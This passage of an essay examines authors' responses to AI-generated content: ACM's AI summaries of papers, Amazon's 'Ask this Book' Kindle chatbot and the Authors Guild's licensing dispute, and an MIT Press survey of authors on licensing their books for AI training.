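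Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, calls this "a terrible idea". Nelson sits on the library's board, which had not known about the change in advance. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, drew wide attention to it with a post showing a paper's summary in place of its abstract. Another user, wilbowma, posted to urge authors to check their papers' summaries and report any mistakes. Wilbowma had checked several summaries and found subtle inaccuracies in all of them that could mislead even experts. The post gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how serious the inaccuracies were.

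ACM soon made the authors' abstracts the default again. It also labelled the summaries as AI-generated and added the date the system produced each one. It already had a feedback button and said it regularly checked the summaries for errors.

The complaint about placement was justified even when a summary was accurate. An abstract is the author's own account of what matters in her paper, and a reader who wants a short version should see it before anyone else's. Restoring the abstract was easy, and readers lost nothing because the AI summary was still one click away. But this did not make the summaries any more accurate.

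Nelson proposed letting authors edit the summaries, as people edit Wikipedia. He thought asking each author for permission would not be enough, because the library's papers go back to 1954 and many of their authors are now unreachable. Editing would let the people most likely to spot a subtle mistake correct it. It could also let an author delete an accurate but unwelcome sentence about a small sample. A public record of the changes would discourage this, and the library could still decide which version to display.

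### Are authors too harsh?

Nelson suspects that authors judge AI summaries of their own work unusually harshly, and offers two explanations. One is based on the *uncanny valley*, the idea that people find an artificial human creepy when it is almost lifelike. He thinks something similar happens with text. Few authors mind if a computer extracts their keywords or translates their papers, but many recoil when it writes something that competes with their abstract. Even if they find no real errors, they will complain about the phrasing because they know a machine wrote it.

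The other explanation is the *Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, a term coined by the novelist Michael Crichton. People notice the mistakes in a news story about a subject they know well, then trust the next story about a subject they don't. If the same effect applies to AI summaries, an author would be critical of a summary of her own paper but content with one of somebody else's.

These explanations have opposite implications for how much weight authors' complaints deserve. If the uncanny valley explains the complaints, authors dislike some summaries that are good. If Gell-Mann amnesia explains them, authors are right about the errors and everyone else is too trusting. Nelson's own experience fits the second explanation. He looked at AI summaries of a biology paper on bioRxiv, a website for early versions of research papers. The summary for general readers had 88 words and the one for experts had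 107, compared with 219 in the abstract. He found both easier to follow than the abstract, but admitted that he knew too little about the subject to judge whether they were good. Many readers of summaries also know too little to judge them.

Nelson calls his evidence anecdotal. It is mostly reactions on social media, where, as he points out, people with neutral or mildly favourable opinions seldom post. Researchers could test his idea by giving authors unlabelled summaries of their own papers, some by colleagues and some by a model. If authors no longer rated the AI summaries low, then much of the harshness would be prejudice. The researchers should also ask about errors separately from style. If Rivera complains that a summary omits the three towns where rents stayed flat, anyone with her essay can confirm it, but if she says only that the prose is lifeless, another reader could reasonably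 disagree.

### A chatbot inside the book

Amazon launched "Ask this Book" in December 2025 on certain Kindle devices and in its Kindle app for iPhones and iPads. Readers can highlight a passage in a book they have bought or borrowed and ask a chatbot about it, for instance about a character's motive. When the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch asked whether authors could withdraw their books, an Amazon spokesperson replied that the feature was "always on" and that neither authors nor publishers could opt out, according to Writer Beware's *Kindle's New Gen AI-Powered Ask This Book Feature Raises Rights Concerns* (2025).

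The Authors Guild argues that the feature turns a book into a new kind of product, like an annotated edition, and that Amazon should negotiate and pay for the right to make it. Some AI companies already license books for interactive products. The Guild fears that Amazon, which dominates ebook sales, could take over that market without paying anyone.

Amazon replied that the feature extends Kindle's existing search function, so it needs no licence. Amazon said the chatbot uses the book's text only to answer the question, and that the company does not keep the text or train the model on it. It also argued that readers have long looked up answers to such questions online, and that answering them inside the book keeps people reading.

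Amazon's last argument addresses worries about substitution well, because these readers already have the book and may be more likely to finish it. It does not address the Guild's complaint about the licensing market, where the loss would be a fee rather than a reader. Unlike a friend's explanation of a character's motive, the chatbot's answers appear on the pages of the author's own book, so some readers may assume that she or her publisher approved them. A clear label could correct that impression even if Amazon never offered an opt-out.

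The feature changed within weeks. At first it answered questions about the whole book, but after complaints about spoilers, Amazon appears to have limited it to the part the customer had already read. The chatbot then often replied that it did not have the information. The change solved a problem for readers but did little for authors, and in early January 2026 the Guild reported that authors still could not opt out.

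Amazon has given rights holders a choice before. In 2009 it introduced a Kindle feature that read books aloud, and rights holders complained that this interfered with their audiobook rights. Amazon insisted the feature was legal but let them switch it off for individual titles. It could presumably do the same for the chatbot, but its spokesperson defended the lack of a choice as giving customers "a consistent reading experience".

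ACM made the change its authors wanted, and Grammarly withdrew its imitation of named writers. Bargaining power may explain part of the difference. A learned society depends on the researchers who write and review for it, while an author who leaves Amazon gives up the largest shop for ebooks. The Guild also asked for more, since it wanted Amazon to pay, while ACM only had to change which text appeared first.

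Not all authors agree with the Guild. Most of the writers who commented on Writer Beware's post were angry, and one was offended that an AI would tell readers what the author had been thinking. But a writer of five novels and three non-fiction books had opened all of them to AI and objected only to republication. Another expected no loss of income and did not intend to worry about it. People who comment on a website that warns writers about bad deals are hardly a representative sample of authors, so the comments show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

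### What academic authors told MIT Press

The MIT Press came closer to a proper sample in late 2024, when it surveyed about 6,000 of its authors on whether, and on what terms, they would support licensing their books to train language models. Brand, Carrera and colleagues analysed more than 850 written replies, a response rate of about 14%.

Half of the respondents were open to licensing or supported it under certain conditions, usually payment and reliable attribution. About 10% were undecided. Others refused outright, sometimes in capital letters. Only 3% would accept training without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would accept it without consent or payment if the model credited them.

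Only a few authors, about 25, asked just to be credited, and not to be paid or asked for permission. Their answer is still informative because it suggests they valued credit for its own sake. Many other respondents also wanted attribution, and most agreed that an AI company should reliably name their work when it significantly informs an answer. Some authors doubted that a model could ever reliably name the works in its training data that informed an answer.

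The low response rate makes the percentages uncertain. The half who were open to licensing amount to only about 7% of the authors MIT Press contacted. The true share could be anywhere from that 7%, if none of the authors who didn't reply agreed with them, to about 93%, if all of them did. It is unlikely to be near either extreme, but we can't estimate it from the survey because authors with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to reply. The respondents also all wrote for one academic press. Novelists and reporters, who may depend more on sales, could easily answer differently.

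MIT Press also had an interest in the subject. It ran the survey to guide its own dealings with AI companies, and its director is one of the four people who reported the results. This is a reason to be careful with their conclusion that authors favour well-designed partnerships between publishers and AI companies, but less of a reason to doubt that authors want credit, since giving credit costs a publisher little and earns it nothing directly.

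A more basic limitation is that the survey was about training, not summaries. An author could refuse to let a company train a model on her book but be happy for an assistant to fetch a chapter, report it accurately and link to it. Another might allow training because she wants to influence future models, but object to summaries because she fears losing readers. Some respondents did bring up misrepresentation. One complained that ChatGPT may confidently attribute statements to people who never made them, and another expected models to mash an academic book's ideas together with other people's until the nuance was gone. They volunteered these remarks, so the survey doesn't show how many other authors shared their concerns.

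Several respondents welcomed AI because it could spread their ideas. One thought training would make an author's ideas more likely to enter "the intellectual landscape", and another was happy to contribute to it with or without a name attached. An author's ideas could spread this way without the author gaining any readers, though.

Nelson makes a more specific case for summaries. He writes for other researchers and considers writing for school pupils a different skill, so he thinks summarizing his work for pupils would be a good use of a language model. He would lose almost no readers, since few teenagers read conference papers on digital libraries, and a few might become curious enough to try one. He expects some simplification and perhaps some outright errors. Authors may reasonably be less tolerant of the errors, because a pupil who knows the work only from a summary is unlikely to notice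 them.
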